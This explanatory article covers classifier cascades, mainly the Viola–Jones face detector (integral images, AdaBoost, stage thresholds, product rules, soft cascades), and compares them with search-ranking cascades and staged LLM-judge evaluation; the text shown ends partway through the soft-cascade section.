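# Cascades in face detection and web search as precedents for staged AI judges

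## What is a cascade, and why compare AI judges with face detectors and search engines?

A cascade is a sequence of tests in which many items leave before the last test. Engineers build one when they have a great many items to sort and an accurate test would take too long, or cost too much, to run on all of them. The first test is fast and cheap but rather crude, and it runs on every item. Later tests, which usually take more time or money, run only on the items that earlier tests left undecided.

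Engineers have long used cascades in face detection and web search. The computer scientists Paul Viola and Michael Jones set the pattern for face detection in 2001. In web search, an engine narrows a vast collection of pages to a short list of results in several steps. A newer kind of cascade evaluates AI systems, and its tests are AI models that grade the output of other models.

### Many items, few that matter

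A face can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a face detector has to check small square windows at every position and at many sizes. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) reports 507 faces among 75 million windows in one difficult set of test images. Running all 38 of the detector's tests on a window takes more than 80,000 operations, but the average window took only about 270 processor instructions because the first few tests rejected nearly all windows.

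Web search is lopsided in the same way. Almost every page is irrelevant to any given query, and a search engine may have to score hundreds of thousands of documents within a few milliseconds, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012) point out in *Classifier Cascade for Minimizing Feature Evaluation Cost*. The paper also describes a commercial spam filter that must average less than 10 milliseconds per message. The filter can take 30 milliseconds on the occasional message that hides its text in an image, provided that it can classify most of the others in under a millisecond from the sender's address alone. Suppose nine messages in ten take 1 millisecond and the tenth takes 31. The average is then 4 milliseconds, well within the limit.

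### The basic terms, with counts

A stage is one test in a cascade, together with the rule that decides which items go on. The stage computes one or more features of each item and combines them into a score. In a face detector, a feature might be the difference in brightness between two neighboring patches of the window. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. A stage's survivors are the items that reach it.

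The base rate is the share of all items that are of the kind being sought. The detection rate, which search engineers call recall, is the share of the sought items that a stage or a whole cascade keeps. The false positive rate is the share of unwanted items that it keeps.

The table follows 100,000 imaginary windows, 100 of them faces, through two stages. The false positive rates come from Viola and Jones, whose first stage dropped about half of the non-faces and whose second dropped 80%. Both of their stages kept nearly all the faces. The table's loss of one face at each stage is made up to show the arithmetic.

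| Point in the cascade | Faces | Non-faces | All windows | Base rate here | Detection rate of this stage | False positive rate of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering stage 1 | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 50% |
| Entering stage 2 | 99 | 49,950 | 50,049 | 0.2% | 99% | 20% |
| Leaving stage 2 | 98 | 9,990 | 10,088 | 1.0% | | |

Each stage's rates apply only to the inputs that reach it, so the rates for the whole cascade are found by multiplying the stages' rates together. The two stages together keep 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the faces and 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the non-faces. With a base rate this low, a 10% false positive rate still leaves about a hundred non-faces for every face, so a real detector needs many more stages.

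The first two stages already save a lot of computation. Suppose the first stage takes 1 unit of computation per window, the second takes 10, and an accurate final test takes 1,000. Running the final test on every window would take 100 million units. With the first two stages in front, the first uses 100,000 units, the second about 500,000 and the final test about 10.1 million, for a total of roughly 10.7 million. Most of that total is spent running the final test on the 9,990 non-faces that both earlier stages let through.

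Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other. When a high score means "probably a face", a lower threshold keeps more faces but also more non-faces. Viola and Jones adjusted their first stage, which used only two features, until it kept every face in a validation set, and they accepted a false positive rate of 50%. That rate would be far too high for a detector working alone, but it is acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, because a wrongly kept window only requires some extra computation, while later stages cannot recover a wrongly dropped face.

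### Rejection cascades: an early "no" is final

Cascades differ in what an early stage may do with an item, and this determines which mistakes later stages can correct. In a rejection cascade, an early stage can reject an item, but an item is accepted only if it passes every stage. Viola and Jones built their detector this way, and *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) describes most later detection cascades as following the same plan.

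A window that shows a patch of blank wall fails the first stage, and the detector does no more work on it. A window that shows a well-lit face passes all 38 stages and is labeled as a face. A window that shows a bush whose shadows resemble eyes may pass the first two stages, but any of the remaining 36 can reject it. If a window shows a real face, half in shadow, that scores just below the second stage's threshold, the detector rejects it. The later stages use more features and might well have recognized the face, but they never run on it.

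A rejection cascade therefore cannot recover a wrong no, at whatever stage it occurs. A wrong yes becomes final only at the last stage.

Putting an obvious face through every test wastes little computation because faces are rare. In the table above, a first stage that could also accept faces outright would spare at most 100 of the 100,000 windows any further work, and it could wrongly accept windows that contain no face. According to Trapeznikov and colleagues, detection cascades work because they deal with few positives and a great many negatives, so each stage can tolerate many false alarms as long as it misses almost no positives.

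### Ranking cascades: nothing returns from below the cutoff

A search engine has to produce an ordered list, and each stage of a ranking cascade reorders a list and passes on only the top of it. The number of items a stage passes on is its cutoff. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition in which a first model ranks the whole collection and keeps the top *K*₀ documents, a second model reorders only those and keeps its own top *K*₁, and so on. Each successive model needs more computation and usually ranks a shorter list. The paper describes this design as the apparent consensus of the search field over the past decade.

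*Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (Nogueira, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes a three-stage cascade that searches 8.8 million short passages of web text. The first stage keeps 1,000 passages using BM25, a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The second stage keeps 50 of those, using a neural language model that takes in the query and one passage together and estimates whether the passage is relevant. The last stage compares those 50 two at a time and puts them in their final order.

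Suppose a query asks how to bring down a fever, and a good passage mostly uses the phrase "a high temperature" and contains the word "fever" only once. BM25 ranks it 700th, within the cutoff of 1,000. The second stage, which responds to meaning as well as shared words, moves it up to 8th, and the pairwise comparisons move it to 2nd. The low initial rank did no harm because the second stage scored the passage afresh. But if BM25 had ranked it 1,001st, it would have dropped out, and no later model could have moved it up. A passage with no words in common with the query would not have entered the list. Nogueira and colleagues therefore want the first stage to aim for recall, even if it lets in irrelevant passages, since later stages can discard them.

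Whether an item survives a cutoff depends on the other items' scores as well as its own, whereas a threshold depends only on the item's own score. The same passage with the same score may therefore survive a cutoff in a small collection but fail in a large one.

Computation limits how generous the cutoff can be. Comparing 50 passages in pairs, in both orders, takes 50 × 49 = 2,450 runs of the last model for a single query, while comparing all 1,000 would take 999,000.

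### Deferral cascades: a confident verdict stands

In a deferral cascade an early stage may settle an item either way when it is confident, and it passes on the rest. Trapeznikov and colleagues give airport screening as an example. An infrared imager or a metal detector comes first, a slower and more expensive millimeter-wave scanner second, and inspection by a person last. When the first reading clearly shows explosives, they argue, it would be dangerous to hold off for a more thorough test. Medicine has the same structure: a doctor who can diagnose a disease from an early, simple test should start treatment. (Their own word for passing an item on is "reject", the reverse of what rejection means in a face detector. "Defer" avoids the clash.)

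The first reading is enough to let through a passenger with nothing suspicious and to arrest one who is plainly carrying a weapon. Only a passenger whose reading shows an ambiguous shape goes on to the scanner, and then to a human inspector if the scan is also unclear.

When the stages are statistical models, confidence usually means the probability a model assigns to its preferred answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The models run in order of increasing compute, and the cascade stops at the first one whose confidence is above its threshold and returns that model's answer. If no model passes its threshold, the cascade returns the last model's answer, whatever its confidence.

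In a deferral cascade, a low-confidence mistake does no lasting harm if the next stage gets the item right. A high-confidence mistake is final, whether the stage wrongly clears an item or wrongly flags it. A smuggler whom the first machine confidently clears boards the plane, and a harmless passenger whom it confidently flags is taken into custody. In a rejection cascade, the only final mistake an early stage can make is a wrong rejection. The safety of a deferral cascade therefore depends heavily on whether its early stages have low confidence when they are wrong, which their error rate does not measure.

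### AI models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that grades or compares outputs, usually those of other models. Its input contains instructions, a question or task, and one or more answers. Its verdict may be that answer A is better than answer B, that a document supports a claim, or that an essay meets one rubric criterion. Developers use such verdicts to score models on benchmarks and as rewards in training (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). The practice has spread well beyond research, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) refers to hundreds of documented deployments.

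People began using LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures were cheap, but they counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, and an open-ended question often has no single right answer to use as the reference. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with the example of a million pairs of answers, far too many for people to compare.

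A strong LLM judge is not cheap at that scale either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the price and speed of several judges on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $12.18 per 1,000 judgments and took a median of 1.89 seconds. JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, cost $0.044 and took 0.15 seconds. A million judgments would cost about $12,200 with Astra and $44 with JEV, and that cost recurs with every new version of the model under test.

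Paying for a stronger judge doesn't improve accuracy on easy items. Li and colleagues found 3,286 items that thirteen other LLM judges all got right, and on these JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 Astra 99.7%. The stronger judge was worth paying for on harder items, especially when judging them meant working through mathematics, code or logic.

A judge cascade is a cascade whose stages are AI judges of rising cost, sometimes with people at the end. The fallback judge is the stronger judge or person who decides the items that an earlier judge forwards. Suppose the threshold is a confidence of 0.9. JEV prefers answer A to answer B with a probability of 0.97, so its verdict stands. On the next pair its probability is 0.62, so GPT-6 Astra decides. On a third pair JEV prefers the worse answer with a probability of 0.95, and that verdict also stands. Li and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.9,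 19% of JEV's errors on a set of ordinary comparisons and 11% on a set of harder ones were confident enough that they would not reach the fallback judge.

Most judge cascades defer in this way. Jung and colleagues' cascade does too, but it gives no verdict on a pair if even the last judge is unsure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast, cheap models, presents a template in which only answers that score between a lower and an upper limit go on to the full LLM judge. Outside judging, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines cascades of language models in much the same way, as trying a small model and escalating when its response seems insufficient. It distinguishes this from routing, which picks one model for each query at the outset.

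A cascade whose first stage can settle either verdict suits AI judges. When a judge compares two answers, neither verdict is rare, so a first stage that could settle only one of them would miss much of the possible saving.

Face detectors and search engines thus have different shapes, and most judge cascades have a third. We can still compare them because they share a problem, and researchers were connecting these fields before LLM judges existed. Nogueira and colleagues liken staged ranking to the Viola–Jones cascade, and Chen and colleagues trace a line of work that applied the face detector's method to search. Jitkrittum and colleagues, writing about deferral, count object detection among the proven uses of cascades and observe that vision cascades often use their early stages to identify negatives quickly.

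AI judges aren't limited to deferral either. A developer looking for a handful of dangerous conversations among a million transcripts has a problem like face detection, and could start with a judge that uses little compute and can only dismiss transcripts. Someone who wants the best ten of a thousand candidate answers has a problem like web search.

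## How does the Viola–Jones detector reject most of an image cheaply?

The Viola–Jones detector decides whether a small square window of a photograph shows a face by comparing the brightness of rectangles inside it. Each comparison takes a handful of memory look-ups, however large the rectangles are. The first stage makes two comparisons and the second makes ten more. Those two stages reject about nine non-faces in ten, so few windows reach the later stages, which contain nearly all of the detector's 6,060 comparisons.

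The design changed a little between publications, so accounts of it give different numbers. *Robust Real-time Object Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes 32 stages. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes 38, the first with a single feature. Viola and Jones's 2004 journal paper, which explains the method most fully, also describes 38 stages, but the first has two features.

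The second of the 2001 papers won a prize ten years later for having the largest impact on its field, according to Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory (MERL, *AWARD CVPR 2011 Longuet-Higgins Prize*, 2011). OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, includes pretrained versions of the detector. In *The New OpenCV 5* (2025), Mallick lists them among the parts moving from the main library to a separate collection of extra modules, and advises programmers to use deep learning instead.

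### Windows and rectangle features

The smallest window is 24 pixels square. To find larger faces, the detector enlarges the window by a quarter at a time, and at each size it slides the window across the whole picture in small steps. A typical picture contains about 50,000 windows (Viola and Jones, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*), so a detector that handles 15 pictures a second must classify 750,000 windows a second. Viola and Jones's 700 MHz processor had about 930 clock cycles for each window, far too few to run all 38 stages.

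Viola and Jones used three kinds of feature. A two-rectangle feature is the difference between the pixel sums of two adjacent rectangles of the same size, so it responds to an edge between light and dark. A three-rectangle feature subtracts the sums of the two outer rectangles from the sum of the middle one and responds to a stripe. A four-rectangle feature is the difference between the sums of the two diagonal pairs in a two-by-two block.

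These rectangle features are crude, as Viola and Jones acknowledged. They respond only to vertical, horizontal and diagonal structure, while other filters of the time could follow a boundary at any angle. But there are many of them. Wang (2014), in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, reimplemented the detector and counted 162,336 features across every position and size that fits in a 24 × 24 window, which has only 576 pixels.

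### The integral image: four look-ups for any rectangle

Adding up the pixels of a large rectangle one by one would be slow, and the detector would repeat much of the same addition for every overlapping window. Viola and Jones avoided this by first computing an integral image, a table with one entry for each pixel of the picture. The entry at position (x, y) is the sum of all pixel values above and to the left of that position, including the pixel itself:

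ii(x, y) = sum of i(x′, y′) over all x′ ≤ x and y′ ≤ y

Here i is the original picture and ii is the integral image. One pass over the picture is enough to fill in the table, because each entry equals the entry above it plus the running total of the current row. A picture of nine pixels shows how it works:

| Row | Pixel values | Integral image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 12, 21 |
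| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 12, 27, 45 |

The two-by-two block at the bottom right has pixels 5, 6, 8 and 9, which sum to 28. To get the same number from the integral image, we start with 45, the sum of the whole picture. We then subtract 6, the sum of the row above the block, and 12, the sum of the column to its left. Both sums include the top left pixel, so we add its value of 1 back once, which gives 45 − 6 − 12 + 1 = 28.

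With an integral image, summing a rectangular block of pixels takes four look-ups whatever the block's size. This saves no look-ups for a block of four pixels, but it saves 9,996 for a block of 10,000. Adjacent rectangles share corners, so a two-rectangle feature needs six look-ups instead of eight, a three-rectangle feature needs eight, and a four-rectangle feature needs nine.

A large feature takes no more computation than a small one, so the detector can search for large faces by enlarging its features. Most earlier detectors stayed at one size and searched a "pyramid" of progressively smaller copies of the picture. Viola and Jones estimated that just building a 12-level pyramid for a picture of 384 × 288 pixels would take about 0.05 seconds on their processor, which is most of the 0.067 seconds their detector took to process the entire picture.

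The detector also adjusts each feature for the contrast of its window, so that it can cope with differences in lighting. It measures contrast as the standard deviation of the pixel values. The variance is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean. The first integral image gives the mean, and a second one, built from squared pixel values, gives the mean of the squares in a few more look-ups.

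### AdaBoost picks one feature per round

Computing all of the roughly 160,000 features for every window would still be far too slow. Viola and Jones expected that a very small number of well-chosen features would be enough. They chose them using AdaBoost, a learning algorithm by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire that combines many weak classifiers, which need only do somewhat better than chance, into a strong one. Viola and Jones limited each weak classifier to a single feature, so each round of AdaBoost adds one feature to the detector.

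A weak classifier consists of a feature, a threshold and a direction. For example, it might output 1 (face) when a band across the window is darker than the band below it by more than a certain amount, and 0 otherwise. Training begins with example windows that people have labeled as faces or non-faces. Every example has a weight, and at the start the faces together have half the total weight and the non-faces the other half. Each round then has three steps:

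1. For every feature, find the threshold and direction with the lowest weighted error. Keep the feature whose error is lowest of all, and call that error ε.
2. Multiply the weight of each example that the new weak classifier got right by β = ε / (1 − ε). Then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
3. Give the weak classifier a vote of α = log(1/β) in the final decision.

Suppose the best weak classifier in the first round has an error of 0.2. Then β is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by β reduces the total weight of the examples it classified correctly from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as the weight of those it misclassified. After rescaling, its mistakes make up half the total weight. The same classifier would now have an error of one half, no better than chance, so the next round has to find one that does better on those mistakes.

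This first weak classifier has a vote of log 4, or about 1.39. One with an error of 0.4 would have a vote of log 1.5, or about 0.41. In Viola and Jones's training, features chosen early had errors between 0.1 and 0.3, while those chosen later, when the remaining examples were harder, had errors between 0.4 and 0.5. The strong classifier adds the votes of the weak classifiers that output 1 for a window. With AdaBoost's standard threshold, it labels the window a face if their sum is at least half the sum of all the classifiers' votes.

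With 20,000 examples and 160,000 features, the first step must search 3.2 billion different weak classifiers. The algorithm sorts the examples by the value of a feature and finds that feature's best threshold in a single pass through the sorted list. Choosing the hundredth feature takes no more work than choosing the first, because the weights already contain everything needed from earlier rounds. Viola and Jones estimate that selecting 200 features takes about 10¹¹ operations. A more obvious method, which tests each candidate by adding it to the existing classifier and measuring the result, would have taken about 10¹⁶.

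The first two features that AdaBoost chose are easy to interpret. One compares the brightness of the eye region with that of the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. The other compares the brightness of the eyes with that of the bridge of the nose.

A single classifier made of 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one non-face in 14,084. In a picture with 50,000 windows, that rate produces three or four false alarms. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million, or about one false alarm in every twenty pictures. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per picture, and adding features to make it more accurate would have made it slower.

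### Lowering the threshold to keep the faces

The cascade rejects most of an image with little computation by running small classifiers first. Viola and Jones lowered each stage's threshold below AdaBoost's standard value so that these classifiers would keep nearly all the faces.

For example, a stage might have two features whose votes are 1.39 and 0.41. The standard threshold is half of the total, or 0.90, so the first feature alone decides whether a window passes. With the threshold at 0.40, a window passes if either feature indicates a face.

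The two-feature stage takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones doubted that any simpler filter could reject as much. They estimated that comparing the window with even a simple template image of a face would take at least 20 times as many operations.

Adjusting the threshold after training is a slightly awkward fix, because AdaBoost has already selected its features to reduce both kinds of error. A different pair of features might reject more non-faces while keeping 99% of the faces. In their paper on asymmetric AdaBoost, Viola and Jones tried to build the preference for keeping faces into the training.

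Viola and Jones make missing a face count more than a false alarm by increasing the weight of faces relative to non-faces before each round of AdaBoost. For example, to make a miss count 16 times as much over four rounds, they double the relative weight of faces before each round, since 2⁴ = 16. Applying the full factor of 16 at the start works poorly because AdaBoost rebalances the weights after every round. The extra weight then affects only the choice of the first feature, and both kinds of error count equally in later rounds.

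For classifiers with four features, spreading the weight over the rounds of training cut false positives by about 20% at a detection rate of 99%, compared with adding it all at the start. In a complete cascade, it halved the number of false detections at a detection rate of 91%. Viola and Jones acknowledged that the second comparison is less controlled, because each cascade's early stages determined which non-faces its later stages trained on.

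### Training each stage on the mistakes of the stages before it

The designer of a cascade sets three targets: the largest false positive rate that any one stage may have, the smallest detection rate that any one stage may have, and a false positive rate for the whole cascade. Viola and Jones give a procedure that builds the stages in order:

1. Add a feature to the current stage and retrain the stage with AdaBoost.
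2. Lower the stage's threshold until the stage meets its target for the detection rate. Measure this on a validation set, which is a set of labeled examples kept out of training.
3. Check the stage's false positive rate at that threshold. If it is above the target, go back to step 1.
4. If the whole cascade still has too many false positives, throw away the current non-faces. Run the cascade built so far on pictures that contain no faces, and collect the windows that it wrongly accepts. Train the next stage on these.

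Suppose each stage must keep 99% of faces and let through at most 50% of non-faces. With five features, the threshold that keeps 99% of faces might let through 65% of non-faces, so the stage needs more features. With eight features, it might let through 48%, which meets the target, so the stage is finished.

The fourth step gives each stage a training set suited to its job. Viola and Jones trained every stage on the same 4,916 pictures of faces. The non-faces came from about 9,500 other pictures, which contained some 350 million windows. The first stage used a random sample of these windows, and each later stage used up to 6,000 that all the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. If the stages so far accept one non-face in 50,000, a search through all 350 million windows finds about 7,000 such mistakes. The next stage can then train on these instead of on blank walls and open sky, which the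 earlier stages already reject.

The late stages of a cascade each train on only a few thousand non-faces, but these are the ones that earlier stages failed to reject out of hundreds of millions. Viola and Jones call this a hidden benefit of the cascade. They also considered training one large classifier and stopping its sum of votes early on unpromising windows, an idea that later detectors took up. They noted that this classifier would have to learn from a fixed set of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 non-faces, because training on more would take too long.

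The cascade makes fewer mistakes as it improves. Wang needed 2,000 new false positives for every stage, half for training and half for validation, and had to search more pictures for each stage than for the last. This is partly why training 31 stages took about 24 hours on an eight-core machine. The false positives collected for stages 21 to 28 look more and more like real faces.

Later stages therefore have a harder task, and at the same detection rate they will pass a larger share of their input unless they have more features. Wang limited each stage to about 200 features. A stage that reached this limit before meeting its false positive target still passed nearly all the faces to the next stage, along with the non-faces it had not rejected.

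Viola and Jones didn't follow their own procedure exactly. They chose the number of features in the first seven stages by trial and error, and in the later stages they added 25 features at a time to save computation. Training still took weeks on a single machine, and about a day once they divided the work among several processors. They wrote that one could in principle search for the number of stages, features and thresholds that minimize the total work, but they thought this "a tremendously difficult problem". The exact number and size of the stages turned out not to matter much.

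### The product rules

The rates for a whole cascade are the products of its stages' rates, as in the earlier count of 100,000 windows. Let fᵢ be the false positive rate of stage i, measured on the non-faces that reach it, and let dᵢ be its detection rate, measured on the faces that reach it. For a cascade of K stages,

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

where F is the false positive rate of the whole cascade and D is its detection rate.

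Wang derives these product rules from conditional probabilities. The chance that a non-face passes the first two stages is the chance that it passes the first times the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first. This is true of any two events, so the rules do not assume that the stages make independent errors.

Multiplying the stages' false positive rates gives the cascade's overall rate when each stage is measured on the windows that reach it. A tenth stage that accepts 1% of non-faces among random windows may accept 40% in the working cascade, because the first nine stages have already removed the easy ones. Multiplying rates from random windows would be correct only if the stages' errors were independent, and they usually aren't.

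Viola and Jones give an example with ten stages. If each stage keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces, the whole cascade keeps about 90% of the faces (0.99¹⁰) and about 6 in a million of the non-faces (0.30¹⁰).

The next table shows how the performance required of each stage changes with the number of stages, for a cascade of equally good stages that keeps 90% of faces and one non-face in a million.

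| Number of stages | Detection rate each stage needs | False positive rate each stage may have |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 25% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 38 | 99.7% | 70% |

With 38 stages, each stage can let through more than two-thirds of the non-faces it receives, but it must lose fewer than three faces in a thousand. If each stage kept 99% of the faces it received, the cascade would find only 68% of all faces.

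The same arithmetic applies to OpenCV's training program, which many programmers used to train their own detectors. Users set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false alarm rate for each stage. According to the manual, *Cascade Classifier Training*, they can estimate the overall rates by raising each to the power of the number of stages. (OpenCV disabled the program in version 4.0 and refers users to version 3.4.) Wang's targets were 99.5% and 50% per stage. A 31-stage cascade that exactly met them would keep 86% of faces and about one in two billion non-faces.

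### How many features does an average window need?

A stage costs nothing for windows that never reach it. If stage i has nᵢ features and passes a share pᵢ of the windows that it receives, the expected number of features per window is

N = n₁ + p₁n₂ + p₁p₂n₃ + …

and so on through the last stage. Faces are so rare that they hardly affect p, which for practical purposes equals the stage's false positive rate.

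The first three stages of the 2004 detector have 2, 10 and 25 features. With pass rates of 50% and 20% for the first two, every window needs the first 2 features, half of them need the next 10, and a tenth of them need the 25 after that:

2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 2 + 5 + 2.5 = 9.5 features

The other 35 stages add a few more features to the average. But Viola and Jones report an average of 8 features per window on their test pictures, which is less than the formula gives for three stages alone.

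The likely explanation is that pass rates depend on the pictures. The first stage rejects more windows in a photograph with large areas of plain sky than in one of a crowd or a bookshelf. If the first stage had passed 35% of the windows in the test pictures, and the second had still passed 20% of those, the first three stages would have averaged 2 + 3.5 + 1.75 = 7.25 features per window, leaving room for the later stages within the reported average of 8. Viola and Jones reported an average of 10 on the same pictures in their 2001 conference paper, where the detector's first stage had one feature.

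The detector computes less than 0.2% of its 6,060 features for the average window. It computes all of them for windows that show a face, but these windows add little to the total. Even if ten overlapping windows around each of the 507 test faces went through every stage, they would account for about 31 million of some 600 million feature computations.

### Does the cascade lose accuracy?

Viola and Jones tested this with two small detectors, a single classifier with 200 features and a cascade of ten stages with 20 features each. They trained the first stage on 5,000 faces and 10,000 random non-faces, and each later stage on the same faces and 5,000 false positives from the stage before. They trained the single classifier on all of these examples.

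The cascade was about as accurate as the single 200-feature classifier and nearly ten times as fast. It could not have been more than ten times as fast, because every window has to go through the first 20 of its 200 features. A smaller first stage would have raised this limit.

The cascade and the single classifier were about equally accurate, but the comparison slightly favored the single classifier because its training set included the hard non-faces that the cascade had found. Viola and Jones point out that choosing a good training set might have been difficult without the cascade. The experiment shows that splitting a classifier into stages loses little accuracy when both versions have the same training examples, but it doesn't measure how much the cascade gains from finding those examples.

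### Results on 130 photographs

The 507 test faces, all seen from the front, came from a standard collection of 130 pictures on which several other groups had already reported results. The table gives the share of faces each system found at a given number of false detections across all the pictures. The last column shows results for the detector of Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade, which Viola and Jones believed to be the fastest before their own.

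| False detections | Viola–Jones, one detector | Viola–Jones, vote of three | Rowley–Baluja–Kanade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 81.1% | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 89.7% | 86.0% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 92.1% | not reported |
| 95 | 92.9% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| 422 | 94.1% | not reported | 89.9% |

The Viola–Jones detector was about as accurate as its rivals. It missed more faces than Rowley's system when limited to 10 false detections, but fewer when allowed 31 or more. With 65 false detections, a detector by Henry Schneiderman and Takeo Kanade found 94.4% of the faces, and the Viola–Jones detector found 92.0%.

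The last rows also show the limits of a rejection cascade. To find more faces, Viola and Jones first lowered the threshold of the last stage. Once that stage accepted everything, they could find more only by loosening the stage before it, and then the one before that. Going from 167 to 422 false detections found one more face, and the detector still missed about 30 of the 507.

The detector differed from earlier ones mainly in speed. It was about 15 times as fast as Rowley's and about 600 times as fast as Schneiderman and Kanade's. Rowley's system was already a kind of cascade, in which a fast neural network found candidate regions and a slower, more accurate one checked them. So the factor of 15 came from having many more stages and features that were faster to compute, not just from using a cascade. The Viola–Jones detector could also run on a handheld computer, at two images a second.

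These counts treat overlapping detections as one. Shifting the window slightly barely changes the features, so the detector usually accepts several windows around the same face. Viola and Jones grouped overlapping windows and averaged their corners. Many false positives disappear when the window moves slightly, so Wang's version also discards a detection unless the detector accepts enough neighboring windows of the same size. It requires three for the smallest faces.

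### A vote of three detectors

Viola and Jones trained two more detectors, with different initial non-faces and slightly different training settings, and kept a detection only if at least two of the three agreed on it. At 10 false detections, the three together found about 25 more faces than the single detector, a gain of 5 percentage points. At 95 false detections they found one or two more, and at 167 they found one fewer.

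That is a small gain for roughly three times the computation. Viola and Jones attributed this to correlated errors: the three detectors tended to fail on the same windows, and more independent detectors would have produced a larger gain. All three used the same kind of features and nearly the same training procedure.

### Which faces the detector misses

Viola and Jones trained the detector on upright faces seen from the front. They judged from informal observation that it could find faces tilted up to about 15 degrees to either side or turned up to about 45 degrees toward profile, but became unreliable beyond that.

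Strong backlighting also caused failures because it leaves the face very dark against a bright background. A different contrast correction, which ignored extreme pixel values, improved detection in these pictures, but it could not be computed efficiently from an integral image and would have slowed the detector considerably.

Third, the detector usually failed when something hid the eyes, but it usually still found a face with a covered mouth. This fits the first two features AdaBoost chose, which both measure the eyes. Dark glasses may not change those measurements much, but a hat brim or a hand could remove the contrast that the first stage depends on. That stage would then reject the window, and no later stage would process it.

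Wang handled tilted faces by running the whole detector on the original picture and on two copies, one turned clockwise and one counterclockwise, then combining the detections. This finds some faces that a single pass would miss, but takes about three times the computation.

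## How did later detectors decide when to stop looking?

Later detectors kept a running score for each window instead of starting afresh at every stage. After each feature, or each small group of features, the detector compared the score with a threshold and rejected the window if the score was too low. The methods differed mainly in how they set those thresholds and how much they left the designer to decide.

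### What separate stages throw away

Each stage of the Viola–Jones detector adds up the votes of its own features, starting from zero. The detector therefore rejects a window that falls just short in the sixth stage, even if it passed the first five by a wide margin.

The table compares separate stages with a running sum for two imaginary windows, a half-shadowed face and a bush. Features that suggest a face add to the score, and the others subtract from it.

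| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowed face: score from this group | 3.0 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| Shadowed face: running sum | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Bush: score from this group | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bush: running sum | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lowest passing score, separate stages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest passing score, running sum | −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

With separate stages, the cascade rejects the face at the second group and accepts the bush, which narrowly passes all three. If it uses a running sum instead, it keeps the face and rejects the bush at the end.

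The order of the features still matters. If the face had scored −0.6 on the first group, below the −0.5 threshold, the detector would have rejected it before reaching the favorable evidence. A detector with a running sum is still a rejection cascade, so its early rejections are final.

Zhang and Zhang (2010), who surveyed a decade of face detection, give one argument for training each stage without reusing earlier stages' results. This makes the whole classifier nonlinear, because a window must score well on each of several sums, and that might improve accuracy. But they conclude from later work that reusing the earlier results is better. An early example of such reuse is Xiao, Zhu and Zhang's *Boosting Chain Learning for Object Detection* (2003), which carried information from each stage into the next. Their chain used fewer features than an ordinary boosted cascade and made fewer errors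 in both training and testing.

The second weakness of the original design was that it needed a lot of manual tuning. According to Zhang and Zhang, choosing good thresholds and stage sizes could take months on the computers of the early 2000s.

Many designers settled on 20 stages that each keep 99.5% of faces and 50% of non-faces. Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014) remark in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning* that there is "nothing special about these values". If a late stage cannot meet its targets, the designer must go back and rebuild earlier stages. In *Automatic Cascade Training with Perturbation Bias* (2004), Sun, Rehg and Bobick automated the decision of when to stop training a stage, using a rule they derived by relating each stage's errors to the performance of the whole cascade.

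### The soft cascade: a chance to stop after every feature

Bourdev and Brandt (2005), in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, did away with the stages. They trained a single classifier with thousands of features and let the detector stop after any of them. If cⱼ(x) is the amount that feature j adds to or subtracts from the score of window x, the running sum after t features is

s(t) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + c_t(x)

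and the detector rejects the window as soon as s(t) falls below a rejection threshold θ(t). Viola and Jones's detector could first reject a window after 2 features and next after 12. A soft cascade can reject one after 1, 5 or 11.

Bourdev and Brandt set the thresholds after training, in a step they called calibration. The designer chooses how many example faces the detector may reject in total, and an exponential curve spreads those rejections over the features. Calibration then goes through the features in order and raises each threshold until the detector has rejected as many faces as the curve allows at that point. It can also reorder the features to put those that best separate faces from non-faces first.

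For example, a designer with 1,000 example faces might allow the detector to wrongly reject 50 of them. If the curve allows 30 of those rejections within the first ten features, the early thresholds can be strict and the detector will be fast. If it allows almost none until the hundredth feature, the detector will be slower but will base its rejections on much more evidence.

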